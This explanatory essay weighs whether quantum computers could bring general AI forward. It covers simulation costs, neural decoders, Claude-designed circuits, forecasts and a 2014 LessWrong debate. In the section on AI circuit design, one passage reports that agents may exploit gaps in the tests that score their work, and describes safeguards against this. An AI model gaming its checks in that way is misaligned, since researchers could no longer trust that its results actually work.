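Battery materials are closer to something an AI company would buy. *Quantum algorithm for simulating resonant inelastic X-ray scattering in battery materials* (2026) considers a cluster of manganese and oxygen that may form in lithium-rich cathodes. Simulating how the cluster scatters X-rays would help experimenters identify it, but each run would need 414 logical qubits and 20 billion Toffoli gates. At 170 microseconds per gate, one run would last 39 days, and a spectrum needs many runs. For a lithium iron phosphate cathode, *Quantum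 Algorithm for Open-System Battery Cathodes* (2026) estimates 376 logical qubits and 300,000 T gates for each time step. Storing the data alone would take about 480,000 physical qubits, and the magic states would need even more space.

Chips are made of solids, which are even harder to simulate. *Quasiparticle quantum simulation of materials with the Bethe-Salpeter equation* (2026) describes a way to simulate how light excites electrons in a solid. The simulation needs 4,260 logical qubits for diamond on the coarsest grid and over 65,000 in the paper's most demanding case.

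Current quantum computers can do part of a chemistry calculation, but only with a lot of help from classical computers. In one project with the Cleveland Clinic and the Japanese institute RIKEN, IBM used up to 94 qubits on two quantum computers in simulations of proteins with over 12,000 atoms. The quantum part ran 9,200 circuits and took more than 100 hours. IBM describes this as the most resource-intensive run of its kind for chemistry, but that doesn't mean it beat a classical computer.

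It is also uncertain whether FeMoco needs a quantum computer. In January 2026, researchers at Caltech and the Flatiron Institute calculated the energy of the 76-orbital model classically, with an estimated uncertainty of about 1 kilocalorie per mole. They extrapolated from a series of increasingly accurate calculations, so the uncertainty is itself an estimate, and their model covers only the enzyme's resting state. Still, most quantum resource estimates had used this problem as their target. Step 1 above raises a further doubt, because classical methods that can supply a good guess at the state can often get close to the energy too.

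The case for using quantum computers is stronger for simulating how electrons move over time, because classical methods struggle more there and the starting state is often easy to prepare. Apart from code-breaking, no other use suits quantum computers as well.

### From a simulation to a cheaper chip

Calculating a material's energy doesn't make AI cheaper until someone uses the result to make a product. The US government's Materials Genome Initiative, launched in 2011, estimated that a material usually takes 10 to 20 years to go from first research to first use. Chipmakers were looking for a new insulator for transistors in the 1990s, and Intel first sold chips with a hafnium-based one in 2007. The lithium cobalt oxide cathode dates from 1980, and Sony sold the first lithium-ion batteries in 1991.

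The durations below are rough guesses in line with that history:

| Link | Typical duration | Where it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation and choice of a candidate | 6 months to 2 years | the calculated property is not the one that matters in a real device |
| Synthesis and laboratory tests | 1 to 3 years | nobody can make the compound, or impurities spoil it |
| Manufacturing process | 5 to 10 years | the process is too expensive or damages other parts of the chip |
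| Chip or power source in service | 2 to 5 years | existing technology has improved in the meantime |

The four steps take roughly 8 to 20 years in total, and a quantum computer speeds up only the first, simulation. Even if simulation were instant, developers would save at most two years. The larger benefit would be finding a material that nobody would otherwise have tried, but that material would still have to go through the other three steps.

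Many of the best-studied simulations also have little to do with AI. Simulating FeMoco might lead to cheaper fertilizer, and another common test case, the enzyme P450, helps the body break down medicines. Fusion power is more relevant, since AI data centers need a great deal of electricity. One proposed simulation would calculate how particles lose energy in the hot, dense fuel of a laser fusion device. Google DeepMind reported in November 2026 that teams of AI agents had reduced the quantum computing resources needed for a fusion simulation by a factor of 11.8, according to CIOL's *Google DeepMind Uses Gemini Agents to Cut Quantum Computing Costs*. The simulation would still need 4,338 logical qubits, over twenty times as many as IBM plans for 2029. Even with perfect simulations, a fusion company would still have to build a power plant before it could supply electricity.

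Classical AI is a strong competitor to quantum computers for the first link. Neural networks trained on approximate calculations can estimate a material's energy in a fraction of a second. In 2023, Google DeepMind published a list of about 380,000 crystals that such a network had predicted to be stable, far more than laboratories could make and test. Candidates are therefore plentiful for many kinds of material.

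These networks inherit the errors in their training data. Most of that data comes from density functional theory, a fast approximation that can be unreliable when electrons influence one another strongly, as in FeMoco and many metal oxides used in batteries. A quantum computer could be valuable even if it handled only a few cases, because researchers could use its results to correct the faster models.

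### Quantum computers as a source of training data

Suppose a material's behavior depends on the strength of a magnetic field. A quantum computer calculates the behavior at 50 field strengths, and an ordinary neural network learns from these results to predict the behavior at strengths in between. The network can give answers that a classical computer might not have been able to calculate without that data. Tomašev and colleagues cite proofs that classical models given data from quantum computers can do things that standard classical computation can't.

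The data would have to follow a pattern that the network can learn. If the material changes phase abruptly between two of the settings, the prediction may be badly wrong. The quantum computer would also produce data slowly. At 7.81 hours per energy, a machine running continuously would supply about 1,100 energies a year, while the largest collections of approximate molecular calculations hold over 100 million. A thousand very accurate values could improve a chemistry model, but they would add almost nothing to the trillions of tokens used to train a language model and would be irrelevant to most of what it has to learn.

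#### Learning from quantum experiments

The most solid proof of a quantum advantage in learning is in *Quantum advantage in learning from experiments*, a 2021 preprint by Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues. It describes a laboratory that can repeatedly prepare the same unknown quantum state of n qubits. A conventional experiment measures one copy at a time and stores the results as ordinary data. A quantum experiment keeps copies in a quantum computer and measures two of them together.

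This helps because some properties of a quantum system can't be measured together on a single copy. Measuring a spin along one axis scrambles its value along another, so an experimenter with single copies has to choose which to measure. With two copies, the experimenter can measure whether the spins agree along each axis. The disturbances to the two copies cancel, for the same reason that two minus signs make a plus. One set of joint measurements therefore provides information about all 4ⁿ properties at once.

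Huang and colleagues proved that for certain tasks involving n qubits, the number of conventional experiments needed grows as 2ⁿ, while the number of quantum experiments grows only in proportion to n. For 20 qubits, 2ⁿ is about a million. They also tested the idea on a Google chip, using up to 40 qubits and 1,300 gates, and found a substantial quantum advantage despite the noise.

Unlike most claimed speedups, this advantage cannot be eliminated by a better classical algorithm, because the conventional experimenter lacks information that no amount of computing can recover from the measurements. But the advantage exists only because measuring a quantum state destroys it and nobody can copy it beforehand. A computer can copy text and images any number of times and read them without changing them, so a joint measurement would reveal nothing more.

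Even in physics, someone has to get the unknown state into the quantum computer. In the Google test, the chip prepared the states itself. A real application would have to transfer them from a sensor or a material sample without destroying them, which is much harder. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of the proven advantages are for theoretical constructions, and that advantages on real-world problems have been hard to establish.

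### AI decoders

Decoders in error-corrected quantum computers trade accuracy for speed because calculating exactly which errors are most likely is intractable for large codes. A neural network can learn to decode from examples in which the correct answer is known. It can also learn the error patterns of a particular chip, such as errors that tend to occur together in neighboring qubits, without needing a formula for them.

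Google's AlphaQubit showed in 2024 that AI can decode surface codes of moderate size. On data from a Google chip, it made about 30% fewer errors than a standard fast decoder and 6% fewer than a very accurate but slow one. However, it was too slow to keep up with a superconducting machine. Its successor, AlphaQubit 2, needs less than a microsecond per round and handles larger codes and color codes, which had lacked good decoders.

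In April 2026, a group that included Mikhail Lukin and Susanne Yelin at Harvard described a neural decoder with error rates up to 17 times lower than those of existing decoders. It also ran thousands of times faster, according to Harvard Gazette's *Harvard-led team wins $12M to advance quantum computing with AI* (2026). The $12 million in the title is a US government grant to develop error correction with AI.

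By a rough calculation, a decoder that made 17 times fewer errors at every distance would cut the number of physical qubits needed for each logical qubit by about a quarter. With Willow's error rates, a logical qubit needs distance 63 and 7,937 physical qubits to reach one error in a trillion rounds. With the better decoder, it would need distance 55 and 6,049 physical qubits. The saving would be larger if the decoder's advantage grew with distance. The gain in speed may matter more than the saving in qubits, because a slow decoder can stall the whole computation.

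Language models also guided a search that found 465 candidate error-correcting codes, according to IBM Research's *Can LLMs discover quantum error correction codes?* At QuEra, a company that builds neutral-atom machines, Claude wrote software that automatically restores lasers to working order. Such tasks used to depend on scarce experts, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Automate Quantum Computer Laser Controls*. QuEra's engineers still set the experiment's limits and supervised it.

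### Circuits designed by language models

The most striking savings come from an October 2026 preprint, *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*, by Andi Gu and colleagues at Anthropic, Harvard and QuEra. They asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to redesign eight building blocks of quantum algorithms. Exame's *Como o Claude encontrou um atalho para a computação quântica* (2026) describes the procedure. The researchers wrote each task in plain language, and Claude wrote a circuit as a Python program. A separate program tested the circuit and scored it by multiplying the number of qubits by the number of Toffoli gates. Claude then used the result to write a better version. The researchers occasionally prompted it to search more widely when it kept returning to familiar approaches.

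In seven tasks, the new circuits needed both fewer qubits and fewer gates than the best published designs. According to The Vanguard USA, the smallest combined saving was 4.1 times, for a chemistry routine, and the largest was over 9,100 times, for a decoder that can be used in decoded quantum interferometry (DQI). In an example with molecules, the circuit went from 252 qubits to 142 and from about 6,000 gates to just over 1,000, according to Alto Adige's *L’IA aiuta a semplificare i complessi algoritmi dei computer quantistici*. That is roughly a tenfold saving by the study's score.

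Lupa.cz reports that the gains came mostly from new ways of organizing the calculation rather than from trimming gates one by one. A quantum circuit can't just delete intermediate results, because that would act as a measurement and damage the superposition. It has to undo the steps that produced them, which usually means storing a record of those steps. In a 53-hour search, Claude found that for a kind of division used in breaking elliptic-curve encryption, the circuit can work out the earlier steps from the numbers still in memory, so it doesn't need the record.

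#### How good were the earlier designs?

The size of a saving depends heavily on the circuit it is measured against. For the elliptic-curve task, Tuổi Trẻ's *Claude giúp máy tính lượng tử giảm hàng triệu cổng tính toán* gives the numbers for one of Claude's circuits and two earlier ones. The last column, the study's score, follows from them:

| Design | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Qubits × gates |
|---|---|---|---|
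| Luo and colleagues | 838 | 69.53 million | 58 billion |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 935 | 4.01 million | 3.7 billion |
| Schrottenloher | 1,446 | 1.9 million | 2.7 billion |

Claude's circuit scores about 16 times better than the first design and 36% worse than the other. The 17-fold reduction in gates reported in headlines applies only to the comparison with Luo. For this task, the eighth, the team claimed a new trade-off rather than a saving in both numbers. Other circuits that Claude found for the task may score better.

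The 9,100-fold reduction calls for similar caution. The number of qubits fell from about 190,000 to 2,395, a factor of 79, so the number of gates must have fallen by a factor of about 115. DQI was only about two years old, and such a large improvement was probably possible because the earlier design had received little attention. In chemistry, where many groups had spent eight years reducing the number of gates, the reduction was only 4.1-fold.

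Savings also shrink when the simplified routine is only part of a longer calculation. The simplified circuits for FeMoco-76 cut the running time of the whole simulation by about 10%. A follow-up study, *Reducing the arithmetic cost of quantum derivative pricing with language-model circuit design* (2026), applied the same kind of search to a financial calculation. One of its circuits had a combined saving factor of just 1.31.

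Eurasia Review's *AI Is Rewriting The Quantum Race Before The Hardware Is Ready* raises another objection, about a second DQI decoder. Claude's version uses about a twelfth as many gates as Google's, but it reserves 19 temporary qubits where the worst case would require 665, so it fails on about one input in 10,000. The trade-off is worthwhile because a failed DQI run is easy to spot and, by the formula of Khattar and colleagues, that failure rate requires only 6% more runs.

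#### Why AI is good at this task

A classical computer cannot check a general quantum circuit with more than roughly 40 qubits. But many of the routines that take up most of the gates do ordinary arithmetic. If the input to such a routine is a definite string of bits, the qubits never enter a superposition of different strings, so a classical computer can follow the calculation with one bit per qubit. Khattar and colleagues at Google built an 86-million-gate circuit for decoded quantum interferometry (DQI) in under five seconds and tested it on 102,400 inputs in two and a half minutes, using one processor core. A circuit that passes even 10,240 random tests almost certainly works on at least 99% of inputs.

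With such quick feedback, a designer does not need to know much about quantum computing. Over 100 people, most of them from outside the field, used AI coding agents in a public contest to improve Google's elliptic-curve circuits, and they cut the number of Toffoli gates by about half. Google has since set up a competition with $150,000 in prizes for three more routines, including one for FeMoco.

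The dependence on tests also limits the method. An agent may exploit any gap in the tests, so Crichigno and Flammia (2026), in *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents*, test their checking program on deliberately broken solutions before the search begins. DeepMind's agents had to prove their circuits correct in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Neither safeguard helps find entirely new uses for quantum computers, because no program can score the attempts. Tomašev and colleagues hope that AI with a broad knowledge of science will eventually match known quantum algorithms to practical problems, a much less clearly defined task.

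No quantum computer is large enough to run any of the circuits in the October preprint, but smaller AI-designed circuits have run on existing machines. Researchers at Quantinuum, NVIDIA and Pfizer trained a model to generate circuits for simulating drug molecules and ran some of them on commercial hardware, according to The Quantum Insider.

### Which technology is speeding up the other?

AI is currently speeding up quantum computing. Researchers use neural decoders, automated laser control and machine-designed circuits, and two of the three reduce how large or how reliable a machine must be to do a useful calculation. There is no comparable example of a quantum computer making an AI system better or cheaper to build.

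Tomašev and colleagues expect a "virtuous cycle" in which AI and quantum computing advance each other. AI has already begun to improve quantum computers. Advancing AI in return will take a quantum computer with hundreds or thousands of logical qubits and, in the case of new materials, a factory to make them. AI helps least with the physical work of building quantum computers. An agent can redesign a circuit in two days, but engineers still have to make the chips, lasers and vacuum systems, and find out why they fail.

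## Would quantum computers arrive in time to matter?

A quantum computer can bring general AI forward only if it is built early enough for someone to use it before general AI arrives. Forecasters have estimated when both technologies will arrive, though their definitions don't quite match. Even if the quantum computer comes first, the speedups found so far would move the date of general AI by days or weeks, and perhaps not at all.

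### Forecasts for quantum computers

Most forecasts are about breaking encryption, because that is what governments and banks worry about. The longest-running survey comes from the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian organisation that studies risks to the financial industry. Since 2019, it has asked experts how likely it is that someone will build a quantum computer that can factor a 2,048-bit RSA number in under 24 hours. The average answer of 26 experts was 28–49% within ten years and 51–70% within 15, according to Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*.

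The averages are ranges because each expert picks a band, such as 30–70%, instead of a single number. The low average uses the bottom of every band and the high one uses the top. The experts' average therefore reaches 50% between about 2035 and 2040.

The experts have become more optimistic. The higher of the two ten-year figures was 27% in 2022 and 31% in 2023, according to the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023* (2023). It then rose from 34% to 49% in a single year. The security consultant Marin Ivezic warns in a commentary for PostQuantum, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026), that this jump may be partly noise, since the panel is small and the bands are wide. But moving one expert from the 5–30% band to the 30–70% band raises the higher average by only 1.5 points, so a 15-point rise is equivalent to ten of the 26 experts moving up a band. That seems too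 many to be explained by chance alone, although the panel also changed.

Ivezic's other criticisms are harder to answer. None of the experts was based in China. The survey also closed before the 2026 papers that cut the estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA to 100,000 or fewer, so the same experts might give earlier dates today. And most of the 22 experts who commented on secret research thought it could shift the timeline by two years or more.

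Some individual researchers expect faster progress. In 2024, Aaronson wrote in *And yet quantum computing continues to progress* that he would be surprised if nobody could build hundreds of fault-tolerant qubits within a decade. By November 2025, in *Quantum computing: too much to handle!*, he called it "a live possibility" that a fault-tolerant machine would run Shor's algorithm before the 2028 US presidential election. That is a lower bar than the survey's, because a machine could run the algorithm on a small number long before it could break RSA-2048.

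In a comment on a later post by Aaronson, *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”*, Gidney gave a chance of more than 90% that at least one group would get below one error in a trillion logical Clifford gates before 2030. That would be reliable enough for most known applications, but his forecast doesn't cover how many logical qubits that reliable anyone will have. In *Quantum computing in the second quantum century*, Preskill expected "dramatic progress" over five years and gave no date for a finished machine.

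Two forecasts from 2026 estimate when quantum computers could break the elliptic-curve encryption used by cryptocurrencies, which is easier to break than RSA. Project Eleven (2026), a company that works on protecting digital assets from quantum computers, gives a baseline of 2033, an optimistic date of 2030 and a pessimistic date of 2042. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) describes even 2035 as optimistic. The best machines have 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, and the paper's lowest estimate of the number needed is half a million.

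Closing that gap by 2035 would require doubling the number of qubits every year. The largest superconducting chips grew from two qubits in 2006 to about 1,100 in 2023, an average of 45% a year. At that pace, they would reach 100,000 qubits in about 2038 and half a million in about 2043. Companies can add qubits faster by linking many chips together, and their roadmaps for 2028 and 2029 assume much faster growth.

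### Forecasts for general AI

The forecasts for general AI are further apart. By July 2026, about 1,900 people on the forecasting website Metaculus had predicted when the first general AI system would arrive, and the community's forecast was October 2032. To qualify, a single system has to pass a long, adversarial Turing test, answer expert questions in many subjects, write working programs and assemble a complicated model car from its instructions. Metaculus also has a question about "weakly general" AI, with easier tests and a forecast of August 2028.

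The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, surveyed a panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. Its definition is stricter in most respects, requiring AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. The experts' two answers together imply about a 40% chance that it arrives by 2050. However, the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates AI progress.

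Some of the gap between 2032 and 2050 comes from the definitions. An AI could pass all of Metaculus's tests and still be worse than a good lawyer or project manager, which would leave the second question open for years.

### Which dates leave enough time

The table shows how many years would pass between the first large quantum computer and general AI for several pairs of forecasts.

| Quantum computer | General AI in 2032 | General AI in 2047 | General AI in 2050 |
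|---|---|---|---|
| 2028, Aaronson's "live possibility" | 4 years | 19 years | 22 years |
| 2033, Project Eleven's baseline | none | 14 years | 17 years |
| 2038, around the middle of Mosca and Piani's range | none | 9 years | 12 years |
| 2042, Project Eleven's pessimistic date | none | 5 years | 8 years |

If the Metaculus forecast is right, quantum computers would arrive in time to matter only under the most optimistic quantum forecast. The forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel would leave some time for them to matter under every quantum forecast in the table.

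These gaps overstate the time available, because a machine that can break RSA is much too small or too slow for most proposed AI uses, such as training neural networks. Serious research on those uses could therefore begin no earlier than when the first code-breaking machine arrives.

The indirect route through new materials would also take a long time. If a material takes 8 to 20 years to get from simulation to a working chip or power source, a quantum computer built in 2033 would start to affect AI hardware sometime between 2041 and 2053. That is too late for Metaculus's date and may be too late for the other two.

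The two dates also depend on each other. An AI that could do most intellectual work would presumably speed up quantum engineering, so if general AI arrives in 2032, a large quantum computer may well follow soon afterwards. It would be too late to help create general AI, though it could still help improve it.

### How far a speedup would move the date

Suppose that general AI arrives once developers reach a certain level of effective computation, which is raw computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Suppose also that this level grows by a factor of g every year. A quantum computer that multiplies effective computation by k, once, puts developers where they would otherwise have been x years later, where gˣ = k. The time saved is therefore

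x = ln k / ln g

The best-known estimates of g come from Epoch AI, a research institute that Jaime Sevilla co-founded a few years after his paper on quantum computing. In 2024, it estimated that the computation used to train leading AI models was growing four- to fivefold a year. It also estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three a year. That makes g about 5 for computing power alone and about 15 with algorithms included.

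Usually only part of the work would get faster. If a share f of the work takes no time at all and the rest takes as long as before, the total gain is

k = 1 / (1 − f)

With f at 10%, k is 1.11. The table gives the time saved at different growth rates. The last row uses the old pace of ordinary chips, whose transistor counts doubled about every two years.

| Yearly growth (g) | Tenfold gain | Doubling | 10% of the work becomes free |
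|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 months | 3 months | 14 days |
| 5 | 1.4 years | 5 months | 24 days |
| 2 | 3.3 years | 1 year | 55 days |
| 1.4 | 6.6 years | 2 years | 111 days |

The effective computation used in AI is growing so fast that a one-off gain matters little. At current rates, a company that doubled its effective computation overnight would be only three to five months ahead. If effective computation grows fivefold a year (g = 5), a quantum computer that did 10% of the computing work infinitely fast would save 24 days, or 21 days if it did that work only ten times faster.

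Even that 10% is hard to find, because dense matrix multiplication takes up nearly all the computation and quantum computers offer no practical speedup for it. Most of the smaller tasks that remain can't reach the point where a quantum computer would be faster than a classical one. If quantum computers reduced the time for 1% of the work to zero, they would save a little over two days.

The saving also can't be longer than the time between the quantum computer's arrival and the date general AI would otherwise arrive. If those dates are 2031 and 2032, even a thousandfold gain saves at most a year. The formula would give 4.3 years at g = 5, but most of that period falls before the quantum computer arrives.

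#### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that only computation limits progress. Extra computation helps less than the formula predicts if data, ideas or slow experiments are the bottleneck.

It also assumes that every developer's work speeds up at once. In practice, there would be one quantum computer, or a few, alongside hundreds of thousands of AI chips. The money spent on quantum computers could have bought more of those chips, so the gain should be compared with what the same budget would have achieved otherwise.

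The formula for k leaves out an effect that favours quantum computers, because it assumes that developers keep doing the same mix of work. If one kind of work became dramatically faster, they would do much more of it and redesign their methods around it, as AI researchers did when graphics chips sped up matrix multiplication. Speeding up a minor task could then matter more than its present share of the work suggests. This is probably the best objection to the calculation, but it applies only if the quantum computer makes something useful dramatically faster.

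#### A lasting change in the growth rate

A technology that raised AI's yearly rate of improvement would matter much more than a single jump if many years remained. If the yearly growth factor rises from g to h, the remaining time is multiplied by ln g / ln h. Raising the factor from 5 to 6 would cut ten remaining years to about nine. With two years remaining, it would save about two and a half months, less than a one-off doubling would.

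Quantum computers could in principle make a lasting difference for tasks with a quadratic speedup. Doubling a quantum computer's speed lets it search four times as many candidates in a fixed time, whereas doubling a classical computer's speed lets it search only twice as many. Once quantum computers passed the crossover point, every improvement in their speed would therefore count double on a logarithmic scale. But using more machines doesn't bring the same benefit as using faster ones. Two quantum computers working side by side search only twice as many candidates as one, and AI companies have achieved most of their recent growth by buying more chips, not faster ones.

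### The 2014 discussion

Readers of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* went through most of these arguments in September 2014, while discussing the book section by section on the forum LessWrong. Under the first post, KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence Reading Group* (2014), somebody asked whether thousands of commercial quantum computers would affect the development of strong AI.

Paul Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano, gave the most detailed answer. He was then a graduate student in theoretical computer science who had written a paper on quantum money with Aaronson, and he later became a leading AI safety researcher. He thought "the smart money" was on a quadratic speedup or less for most machine learning tasks. He saw quantum computers as one of several speculative technologies that might make computation cheaper, and thought they mattered mainly because they made cheap computation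 in the future more certain.

Christiano expected classical computers to stay ahead for a long time, with quantum computers overtaking them long after the existing ways of making classical computers cheaper had slowed down. Progress might then be faster, since doubling the size of a quantum computer allows a search four times as large, but he thought other differences between the technologies would probably outweigh this effect. In the very long run, for tasks with the full speedup, searches could become 10 to 20 orders of magnitude larger before they reach the limits of physics.

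Twelve years later, Christiano's view holds up well. If anything, he was too optimistic about quantum computers. He thought the quadratic speedup might extend to the kind of local search that was then the bottleneck in much of machine learning. Today the bottleneck is gradient descent on enormous networks, and nobody has found a practical quantum speedup for that. He also bet that general-purpose quantum computers would exist before D-Wave's machines were useful in AI research, and D-Wave has not yet proved him wrong.

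Another commenter, passive_fist, had run algorithms on a D-Wave machine. He thought it was unclear whether the machine would ever be much faster than ordinary hardware. If it was, he expected a huge effect, because many machine learning algorithms could run on it almost directly. He was much more pessimistic about other quantum hardware. He said progress had stalled and a fully entangled machine with 512 qubits, which he thought enough to break basic RSA, was at least 20 years away and probably more than 50. Since he expected human-level AI by 2064, he doubted that quantum computers would affect its development, though he thought they might greatly affect what happened afterwards.

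His conclusion may well be right even though his reasons have held up poorly. Hardware progress did not stall, and the 20 years end in 2034, a year after Project Eleven's baseline. But general AI also looks much closer than it did in 2014, so the order he predicted for the two events is still plausible.

Two others in the discussion expected a large effect. SteveG wrote that D-Wave's computer already solved a general class of optimisation problems very quickly and that many planning tasks in AI would become much faster. NxGenSentience was certain that quantum computing would accelerate superintelligence, and expected early general-purpose machines by 2024 and wide deployment by 2034. Early general-purpose machines existed by 2024, but they had no effect on AI, and the tests of D-Wave's machines found no general speedup for optimisation. As passive_fist told NxGenSentience, news stories report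 only what a group achieved.

### More computing power, but no new ideas

In 2019, Sevilla and Moreno reached a conclusion similar to Christiano's by a different argument. They distinguished two things a new technology could give AI researchers. One is a compute overhang, a sudden surplus of computing power that existing methods can use. The other is an insight overhang, a stock of new ideas about how to state and solve problems. They expected quantum computing to provide only a compute overhang.

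Sevilla and Moreno based their argument on how research in computer science usually proceeds. Someone first states a problem precisely, then others find solutions in theory, then slow programs, and finally practical ones. In chess this took 47 years, from Claude Shannon's 1950 paper to Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997. Quantum computing had helped with the later stages, by speeding up solutions to well-defined problems, but Sevilla and Moreno knew of no case in which it had helped anyone define a problem. Their paper was mainly about AI safety, which they thought was held back by a lack of good definitions, but they said the same reasoning applied to making AI more capable.

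Quantum research can produce ideas that are useful on ordinary computers. Ewin Tang, for example, found a fast classical algorithm for recommendations by studying a quantum one. This kind of benefit doesn't require a working quantum computer, so it doesn't depend on when one arrives.

Sevilla and Moreno also described how extra computing power could change the kind of AI that developers build. Developers might return to methods they had dismissed as too slow, such as searching through huge numbers of possible designs instead of working one out from principles. The resulting systems could be harder to understand. But the quadratic speedup is too small to make brute-force search attractive.

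Grabowska and Gunia (2024), in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, trace part of the speculation about a large effect on AI to the mistaken belief that quantum computers allow hypercomputation, the solving of non-computable problems. Others who understand the technology very well, such as Spiropulu and Neven, also expect AI to become quantum, but by the mid-2050s, later than any of the forecasts for general AI above.

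### The best case for a surprise

Known algorithms may be a poor guide to a technology that hardly anyone has been able to use. Preskill quotes a 1945 letter about fast electronic computers in which John von Neumann predicted that the uses nobody could easily foresee would probably be "the most important ones". He was right, and Preskill thinks the future of quantum computers is even harder to predict. Nobody has yet run a quantum algorithm with a billion reliable gates, so researchers have had little chance to discover such uses by experiment.

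In November 2025, Aaronson said he knew of nothing in principle that rules out speedups greater than quadratic for NP-hard problems. He added that some of the few known fourth-power speedups had shrunk back to quadratic when the classical algorithms improved. He guessed that certain special NP-complete problems will allow more than a quadratic speedup and that the most general ones won't. A fourth-power speedup for a problem that matters in AI would make the crossover point practical to reach.

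AI might find such an algorithm sooner than people would. Language models already design better quantum circuits than published ones, and finding a new algorithm is a related but harder task. However, the same models can also look for better classical algorithms, and Aaronson points out that only the gap between quantum and classical algorithms matters. Classical algorithms also have a head start because anyone can test them on real data today. And an AI that could discover a revolutionary quantum algorithm by itself might already be close to general AI, leaving little time for the discovery to speed up AI development.

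Quantum computers could also become important if computing power ran short. Neither spending on AI chips nor the supply of electricity can grow severalfold a year forever. If growth in computing power slowed to the old pace of ordinary chips, general AI might slip to the late 2040s, which would give quantum computers time to mature. Each gain from quantum computing would also save more time. A tenfold gain would save 6.6 years instead of 1.4, and a doubling would save two years.

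The two surprises would have to happen together. A slowdown makes any source of computation more valuable, but a quantum computer would help only if somebody found an algorithm that speeds up a large part of AI development. If both happened, quantum computers could bring general AI forward by several years. Aaronson, who has become much more optimistic about the hardware, still expects only "modest benefits" for machine learning and thinks it will probably be a while before even those show up in practice.
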